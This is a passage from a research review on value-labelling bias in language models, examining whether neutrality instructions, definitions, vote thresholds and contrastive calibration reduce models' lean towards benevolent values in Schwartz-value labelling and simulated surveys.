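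They then had the models write about 212 political topics and also told them to express the value they had been trained towards. Base models trained towards deception expressed it more often than any other value. In tuned models given the same training data and instruction, deception didn't reach the top five, and transparency and accountability came first. The tuned models' earlier post-training must have made the difference. Violence didn't reach the top five in either kind of model, perhaps because there were only 637 examples of it.

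Training also raised related values. Models trained towards justice expressed more fairness, and models trained towards empathy expressed more understanding. Whichever value the researchers chose, the trained models used more empathetic and validating language than before. Training a model to be honest can apparently make it more sympathetic too, so a tuned model can show more benevolence even if nobody rewarded that value.

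The data don't support the simplest post-training explanation, that raters consistently pick the kinder answer. The shares below are calculated from Arora and colleagues' counts of pairs in which only the preferred response expressed a value and pairs in which only the rejected one did.

| Value | Pairs | Share in which the preferred response expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 3,590 | 52% |
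| Fairness | 12,418 | 51% |
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% |
| Violence | 637 | 36% |

Raters marked down deception and violence, but they didn't favour empathy. An answer can be full of sympathy and still lose because it is less useful. These shares are only approximate, because a language model detected the values, and human checkers confirmed just 38% of its empathy labels. (Arora and colleagues think the checkers had stopped noticing empathy, since nearly every chatbot shows it.)

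Tuned models may instead have learned kindness by imitation. In post-training, a model usually starts by copying example answers, before anyone ranks its responses. Without any value training, base models expressed a given one of the 15 values in 1.4% to 1.9% of their texts. Models that had only copied example answers did so in 2.8% to 3.0%, and fully tuned models in 2.7% to 2.8%. The whole increase seems to occur at the copying stage. However, base models' texts may just be less coherent and so express any value less often.

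None of the 15 values resembles power or hedonism, and resisting deception is not a fault in an assistant. But the method could test whether a model's preferences affect its labels, which the research on models' own values leaves open. Researchers could train one copy of a model to write in favour of power and another to write against it, then have both label the same texts. If the copies produced the same labels, a model's attitude to power would be a poor explanation for skew in labelling.

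### Which explanation fits which task

For labelling, confusion is the best-supported explanation, since about half of the errors in the Russian test were between neighbouring values. But similarity doesn't explain why models label tradition as conformity far more often than the reverse. A more likely reason is that the models apply some value labels more broadly than Schwartz does. Connotation could affect the choice when two labels both seem to fit, but it is a less likely cause here because "conformity" is no more flattering than "tradition".

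Confusion can't explain much of the skew in the other tasks, because a model doesn't choose between labels when it writes a moral for a story or answers a survey question about friends. The names' connotations can't explain much either, because a simulated respondent never sees the word "benevolence". That leaves post-training as the best explanation for the skew in surveys, though it's unclear how much of it is kindness and how much is exaggeration of the majority. Post-training may also explain why models write so few morals about power, but nobody has compared base and tuned models on that task.

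Of the three explanations, word connotation has the least evidence so far, though each step of the argument is plausible. Text expresses approval, models learn it, and in some models it distorts unrelated judgments. The argument still lacks its last step, a demonstration that a value's name changes how often a model assigns it.

### Renaming the values

An inexpensive experiment would supply this step. Researchers would give a model Schwartz's definitions word for word and change only the values' names. Power might appear as "leadership" in one version of the prompt, "domination" in another, and a made-up word such as "dovrin" in a third. Base models and their tuned versions would label the same texts under all three names. The table shows invented assignment ratios for power, with a single cause assumed in each row.

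| Cause | Model | Approving name | Meaningless name | Disapproving name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connotation | Base | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Connotation | Tuned | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Post-training | Base | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Post-training | Tuned | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confusion | Base | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confusion | Tuned | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Real results would probably point to a mixture of causes. For example, if the name mattered only in tuned models, that would suggest post-training had made them sensitive to unflattering words. If the skew came from confusion, the missing power labels should appear under neighbouring values such as achievement, whatever the values were called.

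The names differ in meaning as well as in how approving they sound. "Leadership" suggests guiding people and "domination" suggests forcing them, so a model could have good reason to apply them to different texts, even when both have the same definition. People should therefore label the texts under the same three names, to show how much of the change comes from the words' ordinary meanings. The test should also use several made-up words, in case "dovrin" resembles a real one.

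Base models need a different prompt, because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. Researchers could show them several labelled examples and have them complete the next label. The answer should be a letter that stands for the value, with the letters shuffled between runs, because a model is more likely to produce a common word than an invented one. Running the same prompt with a blank text would reveal any letter the model tends to produce by default. It would also be better to ask about each value separately, so that a flattering name for power couldn't make the model assign the benevolence label less often.

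People should choose the texts as carefully as the names. To avoid the weaknesses of the Russian test, they should do this without a model's help and include plenty of texts about wanting control for ordinary reasons.

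## Does telling a model that no value is good or bad reduce the skew?

If the names of values sway a model's labels, an obvious remedy is to keep the names and ask the model to disregard what they connote. A plain labelling prompt might read:

> Which of these values does the text below express most clearly: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence or universalism? Answer with one value.

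A bias-constraint prompt has one more sentence:

> Which of these values does the text below express most clearly: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence or universalism? No value is good or bad, so do not favour any of them. Answer with one value.

No published study appears to compare a model's outputs with and without a statement that no value is good or bad. Tests of similar instructions, mostly on survey answers, give little reason to expect the statement to reduce the skew much. In one of those tests, the instruction made a model's skew worse.

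### What the sentence could correct

In the department head's case, a model might pick "achievement" because "power" seems unkind to an applicant. The added sentence removes that reason by making clear that the label describes her motive without criticising it.

Even a slight drop in reluctance might change the label. In the test by Chetvergov and colleagues, when a model's first choice was wrong but next to the right value on Schwartz's circle, the right value was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time. In many of these cases, the model presumably found the two values almost equally plausible.

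But few errors in that test look like reluctance. When a model replaces a self-interested value with a kind one, it often picks the value on the opposite side of the circle, as when it labels achievement as benevolence. Only 6.4% of the errors, or about 390 of 20,000 answers, confused opposite values, and some of those labelled a kind value as a self-interested one. Correcting all of them would raise accuracy by about two percentage points. Removing reluctance could raise it further, because reluctance could also produce errors between neighbouring values, such as labelling power as achievement.

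Neutrality can't stop models from labelling universalism as benevolence either, because both words are flattering. Telling the two apart takes a definition.

### How the sentence could fail or backfire

Telling a model that no value is good or bad doesn't specify the direction or size of its error. If a model labels 12.4% of texts as benevolence when the right figure is 10%, a request for fairness doesn't contain the information needed to correct the difference.

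The model might just use unpopular labels more often, whether or not it had been underusing them. On VKontakte, GPT-4 already assigned the power label 1.4 times as often as the experts did at the stricter threshold, so assigning it more often would have increased the skew.

The model might also interpret "do not favour any of them" as an instruction to use every label equally often. The VKontakte experts gave 347 labels, including 77 for benevolence and 25 for power. Spreading 347 labels evenly over ten values would give each about 35, which is about 40% more than the experts gave power and about 55% fewer than they gave benevolence. The risk is greatest when one prompt contains many texts, because a model that is given only one text can't see how often it has used each label.

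The words "good or bad" could also remind the model of the judgement they are meant to take out of the task. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 all gave flattering answers to personality questionnaires, and the bias seemed to depend on whether a model could tell that someone was assessing it.

### Similar wording in published prompts

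Researchers put related rules into their labelling prompts. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, for example, has a rule that merely naming a value can't raise a text's score. That rule guards against the influence of value names in the text, whereas the neutrality sentence guards against the influence of the names in the list of labels.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) scores each value twice. The first score, from 1 to 6, measures how closely the author resembles a person guided by that value. The second, from −2 to +2, measures whether the author attacks or defends it. Scoring the author's stance separately should make it less likely to affect the first score, though the model's own approval could still affect both.

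The prompt in *VAL-Bench* (2025) is almost the opposite of neutral. It instructs the model to list up to five values, including any that are morally bad or practically unhelpful, and to give those negative-sounding names. A model that follows the prompt can't omit a value for being unflattering, but it has to judge each one morally.

Writers include a rule in a prompt because they expect it to help. To find out whether it does, they would have to label the same texts with and without it. Chetvergov and colleagues' prompt contains no neutrality sentence, so their results could serve as the baseline for such a comparison.

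Other studies have compared labelling prompts without testing a neutrality instruction. *Poking the LLMs*, by Pretnar Žagar, describes a test of eight prompts on 140 parliamentary speeches from six countries, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The prompts differed in whether they limited the model to a list of values, whether they supplied one sentence or the whole speech, and whether the instructions were long or short. The best prompt had a list, a single sentence and long instructions. If longer instructions help by themselves, a bias-constraint prompt might do slightly better than a plain one just because it is longer.

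Adding a sentence to the prompt has reduced other biases in language models. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that large models relied less on social stereotypes when instructed not to. Later that year, Tamkin and colleagues reported in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* that Claude 2's decisions about hypothetical people depended less on race and gender when the model was told in the prompt that discrimination was illegal.

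Those instructions addressed an easier problem. They specified the error, and the model could correct it by ignoring a person's race or gender. A labelling model can't ignore the value in a text, because its task is to identify that value.

### A preamble that made one model worse

The closest test of a neutrality instruction used simulated survey respondents. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies as 5,441 simulated Americans, each with a profile of eight characteristics, such as age, race and party.

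The researchers then tried several changes to the prompt. In one, they added a preamble of the kind used in surveys on sensitive topics. They asked for genuine thoughts and feelings, promised that nobody would judge the answers, and wrote "There are no correct or desirable answers", which is very close to saying that no value is good or bad.

A second added text described the model as logical, objective and inclined to put reasoning before emotion. The other changes were to the questions. The researchers asked how "this respondent" would answer instead of asking "you", and in a fuller rewording they also removed loaded language from four of the questions. For six questions they tried a reversed version, such as asking whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather.

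For nine of the ten questions, they decided which end of the scale was more socially desirable and measured

desirability gap = (simulated people's average score − real people's average score) / range of the scale

If the answers have no natural order, the score is the share of respondents who choose the desirable answer. When 50% of real people and 70% of simulated people favour more spending on health insurance, the gap is +0.20. Another measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

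Each cell in the table shows the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, followed by the divergence. The rows below the first show changes, so a minus sign means an improvement. Changes in bold are large and consistent enough across questions that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting level) | 0.314 / 0.172 | 0.178 / 0.141 | 0.198 / 0.078 |
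| Third person only | **−0.064** / **−0.039** | +0.029 / +0.028 | **−0.043** / −0.017 |
| Fuller rewording | **−0.065** / −0.026 | +0.043 / +0.005 | −0.050 / −0.019 |
| Reversed question (six questions) | +0.012 / +0.026 | +0.157 / +0.121 | +0.114 / +0.146 |
| Logical, objective model | −0.051 / +0.009 | −0.018 / +0.015 | **+0.042** / **+0.042** |
| "No correct or desirable answers" | −0.043 / −0.003 | +0.020 / +0.007 | **+0.065** / **+0.043** |

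The preamble raised GPT-4.1-mini's average gap by a third, from 0.198 to 0.263, and its divergence by more than half. It had no reliable effect on either Llama model. GPT-4.1-mini's gap grew by 0.12 to 0.16 on a question about admitting refugees, depending on how the researchers grouped the respondents, but hardly changed on racial diversity.

Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may make a model more aware of being evaluated, though they didn't test this. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the text about logic and objectivity also made GPT-4.1-mini worse and doesn't mention judgement. Both texts address the model as someone with thoughts or principles of its own, when its task is to answer as someone else. "Your genuine thoughts" could easily mean the model's opinion and not the respondent's. If this confusion made the results worse, a sentence stating only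 that no value is good or bad might be harmless.

The result is therefore a reason for caution about instructions of this type, but weaker evidence about the neutrality sentence itself. The three models, none of them recent, answered surveys rather than labeling texts. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so part of the gap may be political.

### Why asking about someone else works better

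Asking about the respondent in the third person was the only change that reliably improved both measures for any model. Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations, which their experiments can't separate: the model may respond less as if it were being evaluated, it may be less prone to agreeing with the user, or it may switch from playing a character to predicting how people answer.

A labelling prompt already asks about someone else's words, so it has this advantage. This may be one reason the preference for kind values is weaker in labelling than in writing or surveys. It also means that the most successful change in the experiment would do little to improve labels.

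Correcting a skew without checking its direction is risky. An instruction that pushes answers away from the desirable end will worsen the skew where a model already gives too few desirable answers. This happened with Llama 3.1 70B on gay marriage. Its simulated people chose the approving answer less often than real people did (a gap of −0.169), and the fuller rewording moved them further from that answer, widening the gap by 0.187.

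The gains from rewording were also modest. Chapala and colleagues tried the fuller version with GPT-4.1-mini on World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. On a question about having a strong leader, it narrowed the gap between simulated and real answers in all three countries, but the Dutch gap fell only from 0.336 to 0.290. On a question about the impact of immigration, the gap grew in the Netherlands and Germany.

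Facts about the respondent mattered much more than any of this. Removing the whole profile raised GPT-4.1-mini's divergence over all ten questions from 0.090 to 0.265. The respondent's ideology and party provided most of the useful information. For labelling, the equivalent would be more information about the text or the values, which a neutrality sentence doesn't supply.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for a different set of survey questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini answered as themselves, played a person with a given profile, or predicted which answer that person would choose. In all three models, the lean towards benevolent answers was largest when the model answered as itself and smallest when it predicted the person's answer, but it never disappeared. Translating the prompts into Chinese changed the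 size of the lean but didn't reverse it.

Changing the answer options may help more than changing the instructions. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), nine models chose between personality statements that were about equally flattering. Their answers shifted much less towards the desirable side than when they rated one statement at a time. With no clearly more flattering option to pick, a model doesn't need an instruction to ignore flattery.

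### Asking the model to think again

The benevolence-bias study also had the same three models reconsider each answer. The model saw its choice again with the question "Does this truly reflect this person's background, or your own preference?" and an invitation to revise it. This question is more specific than a neutrality sentence because it concerns one answer and identifies a likely source of error.

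Telling the models that no value is good or bad reduced the skew but did not remove it. The researchers measured the skew with a win rate, the share of questions on which the simulated person gives a more benevolent answer than the real one, with ties counting as half. A rate of 0.5 means no skew. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell in all six categories but stayed above 0.5 in each. GPT-4.1-mini's rate moved towards 0.5 on all four sets of survey questions without crossing it.

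Qwen3-32B mostly revised its most benevolent answers, which the paper interprets as a sign that models have some awareness of their own bias. This could partly be because an answer already at the benevolent end can only become less benevolent. But purely random revisions would make all three models less benevolent on average only if many answers had started near that end. A control in which the second message only asked the model to check its answer would show how much the hint about the model's own preference contributed.

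Having the same models play antisocial people was a stronger intervention, but it also had limited effect. Their scores never fell below the human level on social desirability, prosociality or harm aversion, and some rose slightly. Qwen3-32B's win rate fell on all four sets of questions but stayed above 0.5 on each. If a detailed description of an antisocial person only brings a model down to the human level, one sentence about neutrality is unlikely to lower its scores as much.

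The exact levels are somewhat uncertain. In the paper's main results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly below the human level on prosociality, at −0.010, when given an ordinary profile. For the claim about antisocial people to hold, either the nasty description made the model more prosocial or the two runs differed in some other way.

### Instructions that name a value

Prompts that name target values can change the values a model expresses. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) tested such prompts on a version of Wizard-Vicuna, an old open-weight chatbot, and found more of the target values in its replies than with a baseline prompt.

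*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, in which six models completed a 57-item values questionnaire. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Other versions asked the model to answer as a person with a given name, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character the model had invented. The last version, called Value Anchor, asked the model to answer as a person who cares about one thing, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

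The researchers ran each prompt 300 times. They calculated how strongly each pair of values rose and fell together across the runs, then mapped the 19 values with the most strongly correlated ones closest together. Mapping people's answers this way produces roughly Schwartz's circle. The table shows the sum of squared distances between each model's map and the human one, at the setting with the least randomness. A lower number means a closer match.

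| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Invented character | Value Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Naming one value in a single phrase also changed the scores for the others, and together the scores fit a fairly coherent person. The named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and values on the far side scored lowest.

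This doesn't mean that naming a value corrects a skew. Rozen and colleagues measured whether the values fitted together as they do in people, and a population's values can fit together perfectly even if it cares too little about power. When they averaged over all the anchors, GPT-4 still put dominance last of the 19 values and ranked benevolence near the top, as people do. So the prompt changed individual answers a lot but left the overall order much the same.

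Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, examined how much a model's default answers persist when it plays different characters. They had seven models answer two questionnaires, with six options per question, as 200 random characters who differed in religion, occupation, country and other details. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on one option, whoever the character was.

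They measured this concentration for each moral concern with

inertia = 1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Inertia is 0 if all six options are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. It averaged 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for harm, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity. Around 90% of the answers on fairness and harm fell on two adjacent options.

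Some of this inertia is probably realistic. Most people agree that it's terrible to hurt a defenceless animal, and the comparison didn't include human answers, so we can't tell how much agreement is too much. Lee and colleagues also found that three separate sets of 200 characters gave almost identical average answers, with correlations of about 0.99. They take this as evidence of a bias in the models, but three random samples of 200 people would also produce similar averages.

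How much a prompt shifts a model's values depends on the value and on what the prompt adds. In a subset of three models, the average tradition score ranged from 2.48 for characters without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism, and the character's sex had almost no effect on any value. A relevant fact can shift a value a lot, although some of that shift may come from stereotypes about religious people. Telling a model that no value is good or bad adds no such fact, and it would have to shift the values that resist change as well as those that move easily.

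### What an instruction changes inside a model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared models' internal activity when they express a value unprompted and when they are told to prioritise it. They mainly used small open-weight models, such as Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered thousands of real users' questions with and without an instruction to prioritise a certain value. For each condition, the researchers then extracted the direction that represents the value in the model's internal activity, as Cho and colleagues did for morality.

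Each value had two directions, one unprompted and one prompted. Adding either to Qwen2.5 7B's activations made the model express the value more. On a six-point questionnaire in five languages, the unprompted direction raised the score by an average of 1.74 points and the prompted direction by 2.21. The two directions partly overlapped. After the researchers removed the overlap, the rest of the prompted direction raised scores by 1.62 points, compared with 0.47 for the rest of the unprompted one.

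An instruction therefore seems to do more than strengthen a tendency the model already has. Part of what it added was similar for all ten values, which Han and colleagues interpret as a general mechanism for following instructions. If a neutrality sentence works the same way, a model could comply with it and still keep much of its unprompted skew. Nobody has tested this, and the experiment examined expressing values, which may involve different mechanisms from labelling them.

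Prompted answers also used more of the value's own vocabulary. When the researchers steered a model towards achievement with the prompted direction, it often used words such as "achievement" and "goals", while the unprompted direction led to words such as "work" and "project". An instruction about values might similarly make a labeller pay more attention to value words, which is the opposite of what the neutrality sentence is meant to do.

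### A fair test

Testing the sentence would take little effort. Several models, including recent ones, would label the same texts under at least four prompts that differ by one sentence.

| Prompt | Added sentence | What it controls for or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | The skew to be corrected |
| Placebo | "The text is short and complete, so do not wait for any more." | Any effect of a longer prompt |
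| Neutrality | "No value is good or bad, so do not favour any of them." | The bias constraint |
| Directed | "Models often miss power, so check for it before you choose a value." | Whether naming the error works better |

All three added sentences have 13 words. Researchers should use a separate set of texts to find a value that the model misses, and use that value in the directed sentence. They should also try several wordings of each sentence, because one wording could help or hurt for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Running the plain prompt twice would show how many labels change without any change to the prompt.

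Every prompt should come in one version with definitions and one without. If the neutrality instruction helps only when there are no definitions, supplying them would be simpler. The texts should include one set in which all values are equally common and one in which they aren't. A model that merely evens out its labels would look better on the first set and worse on the second.

Because each text appears under every prompt, researchers can count the labels that change, which is more sensitive than comparing totals. Suppose 100 texts express power, and a model given the neutrality sentence adds the power label to 14 of them and drops it from 4. The assignment ratio rises by 0.10. If the model were equally likely to add or drop a label, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. Detecting a smaller effect would require more texts.

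The test must also measure accuracy, because a prompt can balance the totals while making more labels wrong. In the invented example below, a model labels 300 texts, 100 for each of three values. Each cell shows the number of texts under the plain prompt, then the number under the bias-constraint prompt.

| Texts that express | Labelled power | Labelled achievement | Labelled benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
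| Power | 70 → 72 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 14 |
| Achievement | 5 → 14 | 80 → 76 | 15 → 10 |
| Benevolence | 0 → 14 | 5 → 10 | 95 → 76 |
| All labels | 75 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 125 → 100 |

With the plain prompt, the model assigns the power label too rarely (a ratio of 0.75) and the benevolence label too often (1.25). With the neutrality sentence, all three ratios are exactly 1, but the number of correct labels falls from 245 to 224 (82% to 75%). The model uses the power label 25 more times but gets only two more power texts right, so its recall for power rises only from 0.70 to 0.72, while its precision drops from 0.93 to 0.72.

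The second set of labels might be better for someone who only wants to know how common each value is in a large collection of similar texts, but the first is better for describing individual people, because 14 benevolent people are labeled power-seekers in the second.

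## What reduces the skew better than an instruction of neutrality?

Definitions, labelled examples and measurements of a model's default answers supply some information about which of its labels are wrong, which an instruction of neutrality does not. Some of these corrections need only a better prompt, while others need thousands of labelled texts and a model that researchers can retrain. Most of the tests measured accuracy rather than skew, so the evidence that these corrections reduce skew is often indirect. The main exception is a method for simulated survey respondents that removed nearly all of one model's lean towards benevolent answers.

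### Definitions with exclusions

The Russian test gave the models only the names of the values, so an obvious first step is to add definitions. The models' most common error was labelling universalism texts as benevolence, which suggests that a definition should also state what the value does not cover.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* includes such limits in its value definitions, which its researchers revised against human labels. Benevolence covers only the welfare of close others, with the rule "Do NOT label for general kindness, compromise, maintaining harmony, or polite communication" unless that person's well-being is a central reason for the advice. Universalism applies only when concern extends beyond a specific group. The models in the Russian test repeatedly missed this distinction between the two values.

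In the paper's labelling system, GPT-4.1-mini detects the values and GPT-4.1 scores the stance towards each. The system's labels agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.81 between two people labelling independently. The prompt also included worked examples and other rules, so the 0.62 doesn't show how much the definitions contributed.

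Of the ten definitions, only those of achievement, security and tradition have no exclusions, and the prompt also lists signs of tradition to look for, such as mentions of history or culture. The revised rules therefore move labels away from benevolence and self-direction and towards tradition, which is the opposite of the skew in the Russian test. Because they correct in only one direction, they could do harm if a model's skew ran the other way. Power also has an exclusion, which might help a model that overuses the label but would hurt one that already misses it.

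The main risk is that the model will assign too few values. The prompt tells it to leave out any value it is less than 80% certain about, to prefer missing a value to adding a vague one, and to rely on explicit evidence in the text. The applicant who wants her emails answered never mentions power or control, so a model following these instructions might return no value.

The wording of a definition also affects how consistent a model's answers are. In the same paper, GPT-4o-mini judged which values advice should encourage in 50 situations, using several versions of the prompt. Its answers agreed 97.5% of the time across prompts that defined values by observable behaviour, and 92.2% across prompts with textbook definitions. Changing the role that the prompt gave the model made only about one percentage point of difference. The researchers kept the textbook definitions anyway, because they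 thought the behavioural ones might bias the answers.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses a rule that naming a value can't raise a text's score. A reply that claims to support benevolence, for example, gets no credit unless it recommends caring for or helping someone. This rule would be useful for comparing human and model writing, since the morals that models write tend to name their values outright. But people also name values sincerely, and a strict reading of the rule would give "tradition matters to me" a low score even though the writer has expressed tradition. With the rule in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.48 with people's, but the paper doesn't compare ratings with and without the rule.

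Definitions don't always help. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts on 16 datasets covering four theories of morals and values. For the five moral foundations, adding definitions to the prompt brought no significant improvement, and neither did adding examples, asking for reasons or supplying word lists. For a less familiar theory, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, the prompt with definitions scored best on four of the seven and the plain prompt on two. One of the paper's explanations is that the model's training data contained less about that theory. Schwartz's theory is well known, but models evidently don't apply his narrow sense of "benevolence" when the prompt gives only the word.

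### One value at a time or all at once

Chen and colleagues found that asking a model about all five moral foundations at once worked much better than asking about each one separately. On Reddit comments, the F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. They got similar gains when they asked about one foundation at a time but listed in the prompt which of the other four the model had already found in the text. Information about how the labels relate to each other therefore seems to improve the model's answers.

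Asking about each value separately may also lead models to assign too many values. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *EAVIT* that models answered "relevant" more than 60% of the time when asked about values one by one, and about 40% of the time when they reasoned step by step first. They attribute this to post-training, which may make models too agreeable. The 60% can't apply to every question in their main test, though, because they report at least 85% accuracy for this method. In an earlier version of that dataset, people assigned only about 18% of the possible labels, so a model that said yes 60% of the time could be right at most 58% of the time.

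When a single prompt contained the definitions of all 20 value categories, the models tended to pick values near the beginning or end of the list. A fixed order could therefore skew the results regardless of what the values mean. Shuffling the list for each text would at least keep the same values from being favored every time.

An older experiment gives only weak evidence for asking about each value separately. *Eric Fromm at Touché* (Mishra and Morren, 2024) describes an entry for a competition on detecting values in news and political texts. On the validation sentences, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.57 when asked about one value at a time and 0.38 when asked to choose from the full list. But about half of the validation sentences for each value expressed it, so answering yes every time would score 0.67. The paper's best system, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.70. On the competition's test set, where each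 value was much rarer, GPT-3.5 with separate questions and examples scored 0.23, GPT-4o with the full list scored 0.25, and a simple trained BERT model scored 0.24.

### Revising the prompt against expert labels

A researcher with a sample of expert labels can find out which way a model errs before trying to correct it. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev did this for non-English posts. They compared the model's labels with the experts', looked for recurring errors, and revised the prompt to address them. Repeating these steps led to fewer wrongly assigned values and brought the model's labels closer to the experts'.

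The recurring errors were also used to decide which labels an expert should check. If a model often labels universalism as benevolence, for example, an expert could review only the benevolence labels on posts about strangers. This takes far less work than checking every label.

In their earlier VKontakte research, Milkova and Rudnev used a simpler check. Before assigning particular values, they had GPT-3.5 and crowdworkers label whether each post expressed any value at all. GPT-3.5 labeled posts as expressing a value about 1.36 times as often as experts did, while the crowdworkers did so about as often as the experts. The researchers kept GPT-3.5's labels except where the crowdworkers unanimously found no value, and they report that this combination was more accurate than either source alone. Because the check can only remove labels, it suits a model that assigns too many.

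Revising a prompt against expert labels will also reproduce any skew the experts share. Where readers legitimately differ, personalised predictions like those in *Whose Values?* avoid fitting the prompt to a single group. Researchers also need to test the final prompt on new texts to tell whether it has improved in general or only on the texts used for revision.

### Votes and cut-offs

Another way to reduce over-assignment is to run the same prompt several times and keep only the labels that recur. In the VKontakte data, requiring four of GPT-4's five runs to agree, instead of three, cut the number of labels it assigned from 2.1 to 1.6 times the experts' total. It also gave the highest average F1, 0.62.

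Requiring all five runs to agree brought the total close to the experts' but didn't reduce the skew between values. Universalism had the highest assignment ratio in both cases, at 4.1 times the lowest (tradition) when three runs had to agree and 5.5 times the lowest (conformity) when five did. Requiring unanimity removes labels that vary from run to run, but not errors that the model makes in every run.

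Choosing a different threshold for each value works better for some values. When four runs had to agree, the ratio of GPT-4's labels to the experts' was 1.05 for tradition, 1.11 for hedonism and 0.91 for conformity. But GPT-4 overused self-direction and universalism even when all five runs had to agree, the strictest threshold possible. These thresholds would need checking on new posts, since some of the ratios depend on only 20 or 30 expert labels.

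If a model reports a probability for each label, researchers can set a finer cut-off. For the theory of seven kinds of cooperation, Chen and colleagues marked a category as present only in the 5% of texts where the model gave it the highest probability. This assigned each category to about 122 of the 2,436 texts, however common it actually was. Fairness appeared in under 1% of the texts, or at most 24, so the rule over-assigned it at least fivefold. A separate cut-off for each category would avoid this if researchers knew roughly how common each one was, but the model could still label the wrong texts.

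Someone who needs only the totals can leave the labels as they are and correct the count. Suppose that in a checked sample a model finds 80% of the power texts and wrongly marks 5% of the others. The share of texts that really express power is then

true share = (share labelled power − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

Suppose a model labels 80% of the texts that express power as power, along with 5% of the texts that don't. If it labels 350 of 1,000 new texts as power, the estimated share that express power is (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40, or 400 texts. This formula assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates on the new texts. Dividing the count by an assignment ratio from the old sample (the number of texts labeled power divided by the number that express it) is less reliable, because the ratio depends on how common the value is. With these error rates, the ratio is 1.25 when 10% of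 texts express power and 0.875 when 40% do.

### Dividing out the default answer

The correction with the best evidence works on a model's answer probabilities. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* calls it contrastive calibration. It estimates the model's default answer prior and divides it out in four steps:

1. Ask the question with the person's profile in the prompt, and record the probability of each answer.
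2. Ask it again with a neutral profile, "You are a survey respondent.", and record those probabilities too.
3. Divide each probability from step 1 by the matching probability from step 2, raised to the power α.
4. Divide each result by their total, so that the corrected probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols, where ∝ means "proportional to",

corrected P(answer) ∝ P(answer | profile, question) / P(answer | neutral, question)^α

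At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the default counts in full. Take a question with three answers, the third being the most benevolent:

| Answer | With profile | Neutral | Divided, α = 0.5 | Corrected, α = 0.5 | Divided, α = 1 | Corrected, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.316 | 0.186 | 1.000 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.671 | 0.394 | 1.500 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.717 | 0.421 | 0.857 | 0.255 |

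The profile made the model less likely to choose the third answer than it was by default, and the correction amplifies that difference. At α = 0.5 the third answer is still the most likely by a small margin, and at α = 1 it is the least likely.

For Qwen3-32B, the bias fell in all six categories as α rose. At an α of about 0.5, all six were close to the human level, and at 1 several had dropped below it. For GPT-4.1-mini, an α of 0.5 brought the average bias close to zero on all four sets of survey questions. Asking the same models to reconsider their answers was much less effective and removed only part of the bias.

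Both models were favourable cases because they started above the human level in all six categories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a harder case because it started slightly below the human level on prosociality and on interpreting others kindly. The paper reports that the model's answers did not move "the wrong way", meaning towards more benevolence, on any question. But where a model is already less benevolent than people, a further drop in benevolence makes it less accurate.

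A default answer can also be correct. Suppose the population splits 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 across the three answers above, and the model gives those same probabilities both with the profile and without it. The model has no bias, but the correction at α = 0.5 changes its probabilities to 0.20, 0.28 and 0.52, and at α = 1 it gives every answer one third. The method can't distinguish a model's bias from an accurate estimate of what most people say.

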